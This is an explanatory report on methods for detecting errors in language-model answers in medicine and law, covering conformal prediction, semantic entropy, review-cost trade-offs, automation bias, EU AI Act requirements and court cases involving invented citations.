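Conformal prediction gives the user a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee on questions with a fixed list of possible diagnoses, it could work as follows:

1. Experts give the right diagnosis for 99 cases, called the calibration set.
2. For each case, a program calculates how badly the right diagnosis fits the model's predictions, for example as −log P(right diagnosis).
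3. The program sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold.
4. For a new case, it lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 known scores. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce long lists of diagnoses.

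The method can't list every possible paragraph, so Quach and colleagues calibrate a sampling procedure instead. The model generates candidate answers one at a time, and the program discards any whose estimated quality is too low or that are too similar to an earlier one. Sampling stops when the confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Learn Then Test chooses the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence. With a tolerance of 10% and a confidence level of 95%, the procedure has at least a 95% chance, over the choice of calibration set, of finding thresholds for which at least 90% of future sets contain an acceptable answer.

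In one illustration, a model writes several candidate reports on a chest X-ray. The first two mention oedema and congestion that aren't there, and the third is acceptable. The guarantee would cover this set, but the radiologist would still have to work out which report to use. Quach and colleagues therefore extend the method to pick out individual statements that are each likely to be correct.

The guarantee is an average over all questions. If 90% of a hospital's questions are routine, their sets might contain the right answer 94% of the time. The other 10% might be questions about rare diseases, and their sets could contain the right answer only 54% of the time while the overall figure was still 90%.

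It also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration set. Suppose the hospital set its threshold on questions where 5% of answers are wrong, then opens a new department where 10% are wrong. Even if the detector still flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the residual error rate there will be 4.0% instead of 1.9%. Flags will rise only from 2,250 to 2,500 per 10,000 answers, which is easy to overlook. New drugs, amended statutes and model updates can have the same effect, and after any of them the hospital or firm needs a new calibration set.

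### Weighing errors by harm

A residual error rate counts a wrong opening time and a wrong dose equally. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, therefore measures both how often recommendations could cause harm and how severe that harm could be.

One way to include harm in the decision is to review an answer when

probability of error × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

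At $500 an hour, a ten-minute review costs about $83. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and a wrong dose costs $50,000 on average, reviewing a dose is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.2%. For a clerical mistake that costs $500, the chance must be above 21%. These costs are judgements, and many people would object to pricing an injury at all, but using a single threshold for both kinds of answer also implies a judgement that their errors matter equally.

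The rule requires a real probability of error, and estimating one requires labels. To show that the error rate for low-scoring doses is below 0.2%, experts would have to grade about 1,500 of them and find no mistakes. Few hospitals will do that. Sending every dose to a pharmacist is simpler and requires no detector.

Learn Then Test can limit average harm instead of the error rate, because it works with any measure of loss. Measuring harm instead of errors can change which detector looks better. Suppose a model makes 100 minor errors with a harm of 0.01 each and two severe ones with a harm of 1 each. A detector that catches all the minor errors and neither severe one removes 98% of the errors but only a third of the harm. But severe errors are usually rare, so a calibration set may contain too few of them to give a useful estimate.

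### Whether warnings help people catch errors

The residual error rates above assume that reviewers correct every flagged error. Whether they do depends partly on how the system presents its warnings.

The most favourable evidence comes from a twelve-person experiment in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered quiz questions about a fictional company's documents, using a model's summary that sometimes contained errors. They had five minutes per item and could open the documents to check the summary.

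| What participants saw | Accuracy on the quiz |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped. The differences between the three kinds of highlighting could have been due to chance, but participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful. A hospital that chose the interface its doctors preferred might therefore pay for explanations that don't help them find more errors.

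The detector in this experiment was much better than most label-free ones. It could compare each sentence with the source document, and it flagged all 104 sentences that were contradicted or unsupported and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. About 85% of its flags were correct, compared with 16% in the hospital example. Accuracy was lower when Kamei and colleagues swapped the labels in a follow-up test, though they describe this result as preliminary.

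*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested signals closer to those a label-free detector would use. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw either the model's stated confidence in the whole answer, its stated confidence in each step of the argument, or a heat map of the words based on token probabilities. Participants could also search the web and follow links.

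None of the three displays reliably made people's final answers more accurate. The heat map made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because most of the words were unmarked and looked safe. Ratings for each step made people less likely to check outside sources, though a warning should encourage checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for accuracy to improve. The result still counts against expecting patients or clients to find errors by looking at raw token probabilities.

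Showing users inconsistencies may work better than showing them scores. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and proposes detecting and highlighting these automatically. A sampling detector could similarly show the user two conflicting answers if it finds any.

Adding sources to a model's answers can make people less likely to reject wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's advice, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% against 92%). Physicians who already believed the answer may have been readier to judge that the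 citation supported it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, a system that responds to a high error score by attaching a source should check that the source supports the answer.

### Missing warnings and false alarms

A detector can also change how people treat the answers it doesn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, reviews earlier research on people who work with automated aids. These people make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the aid didn't flag. *First, do NOHARM* warns that people may also accept a model's errors without noticing them because the model is usually right.

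Errors of omission could cancel out a detector's benefit. Suppose that, without a detector, doctors notice half of the 500 wrong answers in the hospital example, so 250 get through. With the detector, and with 40% of the errors self-consistent, reviewers see 250 of the errors and catch 80% of them, so 50 get through. If doctors now trust unflagged answers and notice only 10% of the other 250 errors, another 225 get through. The total is 275, which is 25 more than without the detector. These catch rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own before and after it introduces the tool.

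False alarms can cause the opposite problem, where reviewers approve flagged answers without reading them properly. In the hospital example, five to eight flagged answers are right for every one that is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. The research it cites concerns automation in general, so it is unclear how many false alarms reviewers of a language model's answers will tolerate. Controlled studies of a few dozen questions are also too short to show how reviewers respond after months of alerts.

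Changing the review process could help with both problems. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, but they then have to do the work themselves. A hospital can also add unflagged answers and a few known errors to the review queue without marking them. Reviewers then can't assume that every item is a false alarm or that every item is wrong, and the hospital learns how many errors they miss. Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

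### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but as of December 2026 those rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses in courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as certain medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

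Not every system used in medicine or law is high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents to a judge, which is high-risk, but a keyword search engine or a chatbot that explains court procedures is not. The category covers tools that help judges and people who settle disputes out of court, so a law firm's own research tool would normally fall outside it. Lawyers still have a professional duty to verify what they file.

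*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must state the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't set a minimum or specify which metrics are relevant. *Recital 74* adds only that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A hospital buying a system with an error detector should therefore ask for the residual error rate at a stated threshold, the share of answers flagged at that threshold, and the kinds of question in the test. An AUROC alone wouldn't show how many errors would remain or how much review the hospital would have to pay for.

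Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies have published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

*Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An error score could help people meet these aims, but the article doesn't require one.

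*Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They could draw answers for a random audit from the logs if the logs also include unflagged answers.

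*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can explain the bias in a manual, but a hospital decides how many flagged answers a reviewer must check per hour.

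## Error detection in medicine

In medicine, the task largely determines who could notice an error. A pharmacist can question a dose and a radiologist can look at an X-ray again, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash has nothing to compare the answer with. The task also affects which detectors work.

### Answering clinical questions

An answer to a clinical question can be wrong because it says something false or because it leaves something out. *WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on women's health, counts both kinds of error. The share of responses with an unsafe statement or omission ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models usually recognised urgent cases (88.7–100%), but were much less consistent in recognising when a treatment would be unsuitable for the patient (18.4–94.3%). A specialist might notice a missing warning, but someone who had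 to ask the question probably wouldn't, and neither would a detector that scores only what the model wrote.

*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disagreement among a model's repeated answers to a question reveals errors. The researchers took more than 1,600 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, rewrote them as short-answer questions, and put each to GPT-4o ten times. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen them in training. It answered about half of them correctly. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for its count-based version and 0.62 for perplexity.

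Three specialists also checked 105 of the questions, and the AUROC measured against their verdicts was 0.97. This figure is probably too high, because the specialists saw the answers sorted into groups and so knew how much the model's answers differed when they judged whether it was right. Their verdicts are also hard to reconcile. When all ten answers fell into one group, they marked the group's meaning correct 90% of the time, but marked the lowest-perplexity answer, which belongs to that group, correct only 57% of the time. Either some groups mixed different meanings or the specialists judged groups and single answers by different standards. The figure of 0.76 is a safer guide to what a hospital could expect.

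The specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of the questions. Semantic entropy can still rank answers when the grouping is imperfect, because an unsure model's answers tend to fall into more groups. But the 90% figure matches 19 correct answers out of 21, so about one in ten unanimous answers was wrong even by the more generous count.

Token probabilities work better on multiple-choice questions, though doctors' questions rarely come with options. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that, on licensing exams in several languages, the probability of GPT-4o's chosen answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.87. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so its probability doesn't depend on how the model words it.

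Language models differ in calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the models it tested on medical questions, but only fifth in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and first in calibration. A hospital that chose its model by accuracy alone could end up with less useful confidence scores.

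Withholding uncertain answers can also leave many questions unanswered. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* sampled 41 answers per question from Flan-PaLM, an early Google model, and withheld answers to the 45% of questions on which the samples agreed least. Accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, so more than one in six of the released answers was still wrong. Current models are more accurate, but a hospital would still have to decide how many unanswered questions it could accept.

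### Diagnosis and treatment

A model's answer can contain the wrong diagnosis, or the right diagnosis with a treatment that doesn't suit the patient. The treating doctor is best placed to notice the error, but a doctor who consults the model may be unsure of the answer. The error may become clear only when the patient fails to improve.

*Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (Savage, Wang and colleagues) compared stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among 15 answers as signals of error on open-ended cases. The cases came from US licensing exams, published case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set that two of the researchers wrote. Two physicians graded each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements.

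Agreement among answers was usually the best signal. The table gives the AUROC of whichever measure of agreement worked best for each model.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Most signals predicted errors in diagnosis better than errors in treatment. One possible reason is that a patient usually has one main diagnosis but may have several acceptable treatments.

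The choice of measure also affects whether a hospital needs labels. Comparing the answers' embeddings ranked them best, but the scores didn't match real probabilities, and correcting the scores requires cases with known answers. Having GPT-4 count how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one ranked them slightly less well but gave more realistic probabilities. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

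When a model is unsure about an ordinary case, its answers tend to vary. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) instead presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which familiar details point to the wrong answer. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain haemorrhage, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a haemorrhage was possible. Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole set, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

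The researchers put each question to the models 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. The models repeated their answers more consistently than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were generally more overconfident than larger ones. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 got eight wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs and nine right at least that often. On the eight it usually got wrong, it may not have chosen the same wrong option each time. The study used models from around the end of 2024, and newer ones may avoid these particular errors.

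### What reasoning errors imply for sampling

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) covered 11 models and seven tasks. Physicians who reviewed errors for the study found that 64–72% of those remaining came from faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. For example, a model might attribute a cough to a new drug that the patient first took a week after the cough began.

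This suggests that methods built to find arbitrary answers may miss many medical errors, because faulty reasoning can produce the same error repeatedly, while guesses at a missing fact tend to vary. The study did not test this inference, but the overconfidence that Kim and colleagues found on their trick questions fits it.

In the women's health exam study, however, Penny-Dimri and colleagues had a model sort the questions into those that test knowledge and those that test reasoning. GPT-4o was less accurate on reasoning (39% against 56%), but semantic entropy detected its errors about equally well on both types, with AUROCs of 0.77 for reasoning and 0.74 for knowledge. Many reasoning errors must therefore vary between samples, so the 64–72% can't be read as the share of errors that sampling would miss.

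A hospital could estimate the share of errors that its own model repeats by taking the errors found in a random audit and asking the model the same questions ten more times. If the model repeats most of the errors, sampling is unsuitable for detecting errors in that task.

### Radiology images and reports

A radiology report can describe something that isn't in the image, miss something that is, or get the size or position of a finding wrong. The radiologist who signs the report can check it against the image, but checking every sentence uses up much of the time an automatic draft saves.

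*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between a model's reports to find sentences that need checking. The model writes one report on a chest X-ray at a low temperature and several more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the extra reports support each sentence of the first, and the program flags sentences with too little support. The researchers set the threshold using 300 reports that GPT-4 had labelled by comparing them with radiologists' reports, so the detector needs reference reports before use.

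On 208 other reports, RadFlag caught 28% of the false sentences written by the model MedVersa, and 73% of its flags were correct. For a second model, RaDialog, the figures were 24% and 71%. Zhang and colleagues say that even good report-writing models can get about 40% of their sentences wrong. If MedVersa made errors at that rate, 1,000 of its sentences would include 400 false ones. RadFlag would flag 112 of these along with 41 true sentences, and 34% of the unflagged sentences would be false.

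The program also flags whole reports that contain several suspect sentences. The 57 MedVersa reports it flagged averaged 4.2 false sentences, and the 151 it accepted averaged 1.9. A radiologist could use the flags to decide which reports to read first, but would still have to check the accepted ones.

RadFlag misses some errors because of its own rules. If one report mentions "mild" enlargement of the heart and another "moderate" enlargement, RadFlag counts them as agreeing. The researchers chose this rule because reports written at a high temperature often get small details wrong even when the main report is right. But when they label the errors, they count a sentence as false if it gets the severity wrong. RadFlag therefore can't catch such an error when the samples disagree only about severity.

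Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and withheld the questions with high semantic entropy. With the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 questions. GPT-4.1 answered 499, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%, going by the results for the two datasets. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't match them.)

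The entropy threshold of 0.3 was fairly loose. It was based on base-10 logarithms, so it equals about 0.69 nats. A question would pass even if nine answers gave one diagnosis and six gave another.

The gain also varies widely by question type. The table covers the 500 questions from VQA-Med, a public dataset, with 125 of each type. The number of questions that passed the filter is in brackets.

| Question about | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, after filtering | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, after filtering |
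|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 84.2% (114) | 83.2% | 85.2% (115) |
| Plane of the image | 71.2% | 79.0% (105) | 76.0% | 77.8% (117) |
| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% (75) | 80.8% | 83.6% (110) |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% (11) | 12.8% | 9.7% (31) |

The consistency filter raised accuracy over all 500 questions from 59.0% to 79.0% for GPT-4o and from 63.2% to 76.1% for GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from removing questions about abnormalities, which both models usually got wrong. Randomly removing as many questions of each type as the filter did would have raised accuracy to 72.6% and 74.4%. A hospital could get most of this benefit by not asking the models about abnormalities at all, but those are the questions a radiologist most needs answered. GPT-4.1 gave consistent enough answers to pass the filter on 31 of these questions, and 28 of those answers were wrong.

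Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question and the time at about six seconds if the requests run in parallel. Comparing the answers accounts for $0.61 of that, because the program checks every pair of the 15 answers in both directions, which takes 210 requests. Farquhar and colleagues compare each answer with only one member of each existing group, which would take 28 requests when all 15 answers agree.

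### Summaries and clinical notes

A model's summary of a hospital visit can invent details or leave them out. The clinician who saw the patient could catch both errors, but the family doctor who receives the summary usually can't. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Williams and colleagues of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 33% had no errors, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The model invented follow-up appointments and omitted findings such as a heart murmur.

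When the patient's record is available, a checker can compare a summary with it directly instead of looking for disagreement between several summaries. This comparison can reveal omissions and errors that the model would repeat across summaries.

MedVAL trains such a checker without labels from physicians. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, do this by damaging texts on purpose:

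1. GPT-4o writes a text from a medical source, such as a summary of a radiology report. For some sources, the researchers use an existing human-written text instead.
2. GPT-4o also writes a version with errors of a chosen severity, δ. The levels are 0 (no risk), 0.33 (low), 0.67 (moderate) and 1 (high).
3. GPT-4o compares both versions with the source and rates the severity of the errors in each.
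4. A program keeps the pairs whose ratings are close to the intended severity, and trains a model on them.

If c is the rating of the clean version and k the rating of the damaged one, the program calculates

consistency = 1 − [c² + (k − δ)² + (k − c − δ)²] ÷ 6

and keeps pairs that score at least 0.9. Suppose the damage is moderate (δ = 0.67) and the clean version gets a rating of 0. A rating of 0.67 for the damaged version gives a consistency of 1. If GPT-4o misses the damage and gives it 0, the consistency is 0.85 and the program discards the pair.

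The filter is less strict about subtle errors. If the damage is low-risk (δ = 0.33) and GPT-4o misses it completely, the consistency is 0.96. The program keeps the pair, and the new model learns that the damaged text is clean. The same happens if GPT-4o accidentally introduces an error into the clean version and then misses it. The new model can therefore learn to miss the same errors as GPT-4o.

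To test the method, 12 physicians graded the risk in 840 texts from six tasks, including answers to medication questions, consultation notes and Spanish translations of hospital records. The researchers had asked for errors of a randomly chosen severity in each text, so serious errors were much more common than they are likely to be in practice. The table shows how well five models separated unsafe texts (moderate or high risk) from safe ones, before and after MedVAL training.

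| Model | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% → 91.9% | 96.0% → 56.0% | 0.153 → 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% → 78.8% | 65.1% → 78.6% | 0.688 → 0.804 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% → 83.9% | 64.3% → 75.2% | 0.800 → 0.823 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% → 84.8% | 80.7% → 83.1% | 0.809 → 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% → 79.2% | 86.1% → 90.6% | 0.858 → 0.849 |

Training raised the average F1 from 0.66 to 0.83, but most of the gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which had flagged almost nothing before training. Among the other models, the average rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Aali and colleagues report an 8% improvement for GPT-4o in grading risk on four levels, where its F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.587. When GPT-4o only had to separate safe texts from unsafe ones, it missed more unsafe texts after training. The method is more useful for small models, which a hospital can run on its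 own machines without sending records to a vendor.

Several physicians graded 90 of the texts. Measured against the majority verdict, GPT-4o's F1 score was statistically no more than 0.05 below that of a single physician chosen at random. This result is encouraging, but 90 texts with mostly planted errors are too few to show that the checker could replace a physician.

In practice, false alarms would also make up a larger share of the flags than in the test. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 texts and 5% are unsafe. If the trained GPT-4o performed as it did in the test, it would flag 396 of the 500 unsafe texts and 893 of the 9,500 safe ones. About three in ten flags would be correct, and 104 unsafe texts would go unflagged.

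A simpler approach is to show a model a clinical note and ask whether it contains an error. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested this on MEDEC, a collection of notes that each contain either no error or one planted by an annotator. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 classified 66.9% of the notes correctly. The researchers then had GPT-5 analyse its mistakes on labelled notes and rewrite the prompt, which raised accuracy to 78.5%. Two doctors had scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same benchmark.

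GPT-5 did worse on real hospital notes than its average suggests. It scored 57.6% with the standard prompt, not much better than guessing, and 72.9% with the improved one, while the doctors scored 76.0% and 77.2%. GPT-5's advantage over the second doctor came entirely from notes based on exam questions.

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the same collection. Without examples in the prompt, the models missed many errors, especially unusual ones and those in notes full of abbreviations. Adding ten random examples helped them catch more but caused more false alarms. Choosing the ten labelled notes most similar to the one being checked reduced the false-alarm rate by about 15%.

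The prompt needs no labels to run, but the improvements in both studies depended on thousands of them. MedVAL avoids physicians' labels and improved less on MEDEC, where it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%. The difference between these improvements doesn't show how much labels help, because the studies used different models and MedVAL was trained for a different task, which is checking a text against its source. A model reading a MEDEC note has only the note and its own medical knowledge.

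### One dose written three ways

Small differences in a drug instruction can matter far more than large differences in wording. Suppose a patient should take 125 micrograms of the heart drug digoxin once a day, and a model's answers include three instructions:

- A: "Give 125 micrograms of digoxin by mouth once a day."
- B: "Digoxin 0.125 mg PO OD."
- C: "Digoxin 1.25 mg PO OD."

A and B share almost no words but mean the same thing, because 0.125 mg is 125 micrograms, "PO" means by mouth and "OD" means once daily. C looks nearly identical to B but specifies ten times the dose.

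A detector that groups answers by wording would get both comparisons wrong. The table shows the count-based semantic entropy, in nats, for two sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers | Grouped by dose | Grouped by wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 A and 5 B (all correct) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 B and 5 C (half of them a tenfold overdose) | 0.69 | 0 |

Grouping by wording flags the safe set and passes the dangerous one. Detectors meant to compare meaning could make the same mistake. The embeddings of B and C may be almost the same, and a rule like RadFlag's, which disregards differences in size, would count B and C as agreeing.

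For prescriptions, it is safer to compare the answers with a program than with a language model. The program can extract the drug, amount, unit, route and frequency from each answer, convert the amounts to micrograms per day and compare the numbers. A and B both become 125, and C becomes 1,250. The program also has to account for local abbreviations. As Artsi and colleagues point out, "OD" means once daily in the UK but the right eye in North America. Here "PO" (by mouth) rules out the right eye, but "OD" could be ambiguous in a prescription for eye drops.

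If the model gives C all ten times, catching the error requires an outside source, such as a table of maximum doses. Pharmacy software already does similar checks, and a language model is a poor replacement for it. Artsi and colleagues describe a study by Bischof and colleagues in which established software found 280 clinically relevant drug interactions in real patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 found 80.

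### Routine care and regulation

These studies tested detectors on stored questions, images and notes, and none followed a detector in routine care. They show how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, but not how many errors a hospital would prevent by using it. Aali and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would follow the method as clinicians use it. SUDO, the method for assessing clinical classifiers on new patients, was also evaluated on existing data.

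An error detector that is accurate on stored cases may not improve clinicians' decisions. A language model used for diagnosis had this problem in a randomised trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, which Artsi and colleagues describe. The model was about 90% accurate on the diagnostic cases by itself, but the physicians who could use it were not significantly more accurate than those who could not. A useful trial of an error detector would show its scores to some clinicians and not to others, and count the errors that reached patients' records in each group.

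It is also unclear how regulators will treat these tools and who is liable when a model's advice harms a patient. According to a review by Ong and colleagues, summarised by Artsi and colleagues, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments may count as a medical device in the United States and Europe, but there are no clear standards for validating or auditing language models, or for monitoring them once they are in use.

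The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that writes reports from X-rays doesn't qualify. For text-based tools, an error score alone may do little to meet the condition, because a doctor who sees an error score of 0.8 learns that the answer is doubtful but not why. Showing the model's conflicting answers, or the sentence in the patient's record that contradicts its summary, would give the doctor something to review.

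## Error detection in law

A legal answer usually names the cases it relies on, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether those cases exist. Other errors are harder to find. A model may misstate a real case's holding (the legal rule that decided it), cite a case that a later court has overruled, or apply a case to facts it doesn't fit. Databases record many overrulings, but no reference source records how a case applies to a new client. Label-free detectors are therefore more useful for checking how a model interprets and applies a case than for checking whether the case exists.

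### Looking up citations

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with an invented case, SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262. The citation refers to page 262 of volume 656 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. That page contains either a different case or the middle of one. A program can check a citation by looking up the volume, series and page, then comparing the parties' names, the court and the year with those in the answer. If the answer quotes the case, the program can also search the judgment for the quotation. These checks don't require labels, a threshold or access to the model.

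Asking a model whether the case exists is a poor substitute. Dahl and colleagues asked four models from 2023 about real and invented cases from three levels of US federal court. The table gives the range across the three levels.

| Model | Real cases it denied | Invented cases it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17–24% | 0–7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1–0.4% | 66–97% |
| PaLM 2 | 2–5% | 17–71% |
| Llama 2 | 16–30% | 0% |

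When asked whether a case existed, GPT-3.5 almost always answered yes. Dahl and colleagues think GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended instead to deny that any case existed, but both accepted at least 70% of the real cases, so they must have been able to distinguish some real cases from fake ones. Made-up names like SolarFlare Technologies may also be easier to reject than the ones a model invents itself. Newer models probably do better, but looking a case up in a database doesn't depend on the model's knowledge.

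An error score is also a weak tool for this job. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, two of them invented, and a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the chances of catching each invented case are independent, the detector will catch both only 49% of the time. It will also flag about four of the 18 real cases on average.

Lookup can mistake a real case for an invented one, because courts don't publish every decision and a citation may contain a mistyped page number. Invented cases can also appear in legal databases, so a program has to confirm that an entry is a real decision and not a record of a fake one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how databases represent these invented cases.

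### What the court incidents involved

Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about hallucinated material. He had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, though he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

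The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The latest counts may still rise as he finds more decisions. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, so it grew by 879 in about six months, although, judging by the quarterly figures, only about 700 new decisions were made in that time.

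*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an analysis of 342 cases from the database, found invented cases or citations in 91% of them, and more than half of those also contained other errors. Courts probably hear about fewer misstatements, because an opponent can expose an invented case by searching for it but has to read the judgment to notice that a real one has been misstated. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that models invent cases more often than they misstate real ones.

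For Mata v. Avianca (2023), the best-known incident, Charlotin lists ten instances of invented case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Looking up the citations would have caught the invented cases, and a text search could have caught the false quotation. An error score might have added something only for the misrepresentations. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

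An English case shows why a citation and the legal claim it supports need separate checks. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a child, and the written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case, R v J, that does not exist. In its judgment of 29 October 2026, R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions, the High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The judges, quoted in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), reached that conclusion by asking whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, whatever case the prosecutor had taken them from. The child's own barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial. A detector that scored those principles could therefore have been right to pass them, even though the cited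 case was invented.

The prosecutor said that she had meant R v JTB, a House of Lords decision from 2009. That case is real, so a check for nonexistent cases would not have flagged it. The child's lawyers argued that it did not contain the propositions she had drawn from it, which could be checked only by reading the judgment.

The judgment does not mention AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the claim that AI was involved comes from the *Guardian*, which understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search. Such summaries normally don't include token probabilities or alternative answers, so an error score would have helped only if the search company had calculated and displayed one. The prosecutor could have looked up R v J herself.

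Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* describes an earlier extradition case in which the CPS relied on two non-existent authorities generated with AI. The Law Gazette reports that a junior barrister then repeated both citations in another document. A citation that appears in two documents by different people can look as if someone has checked it.

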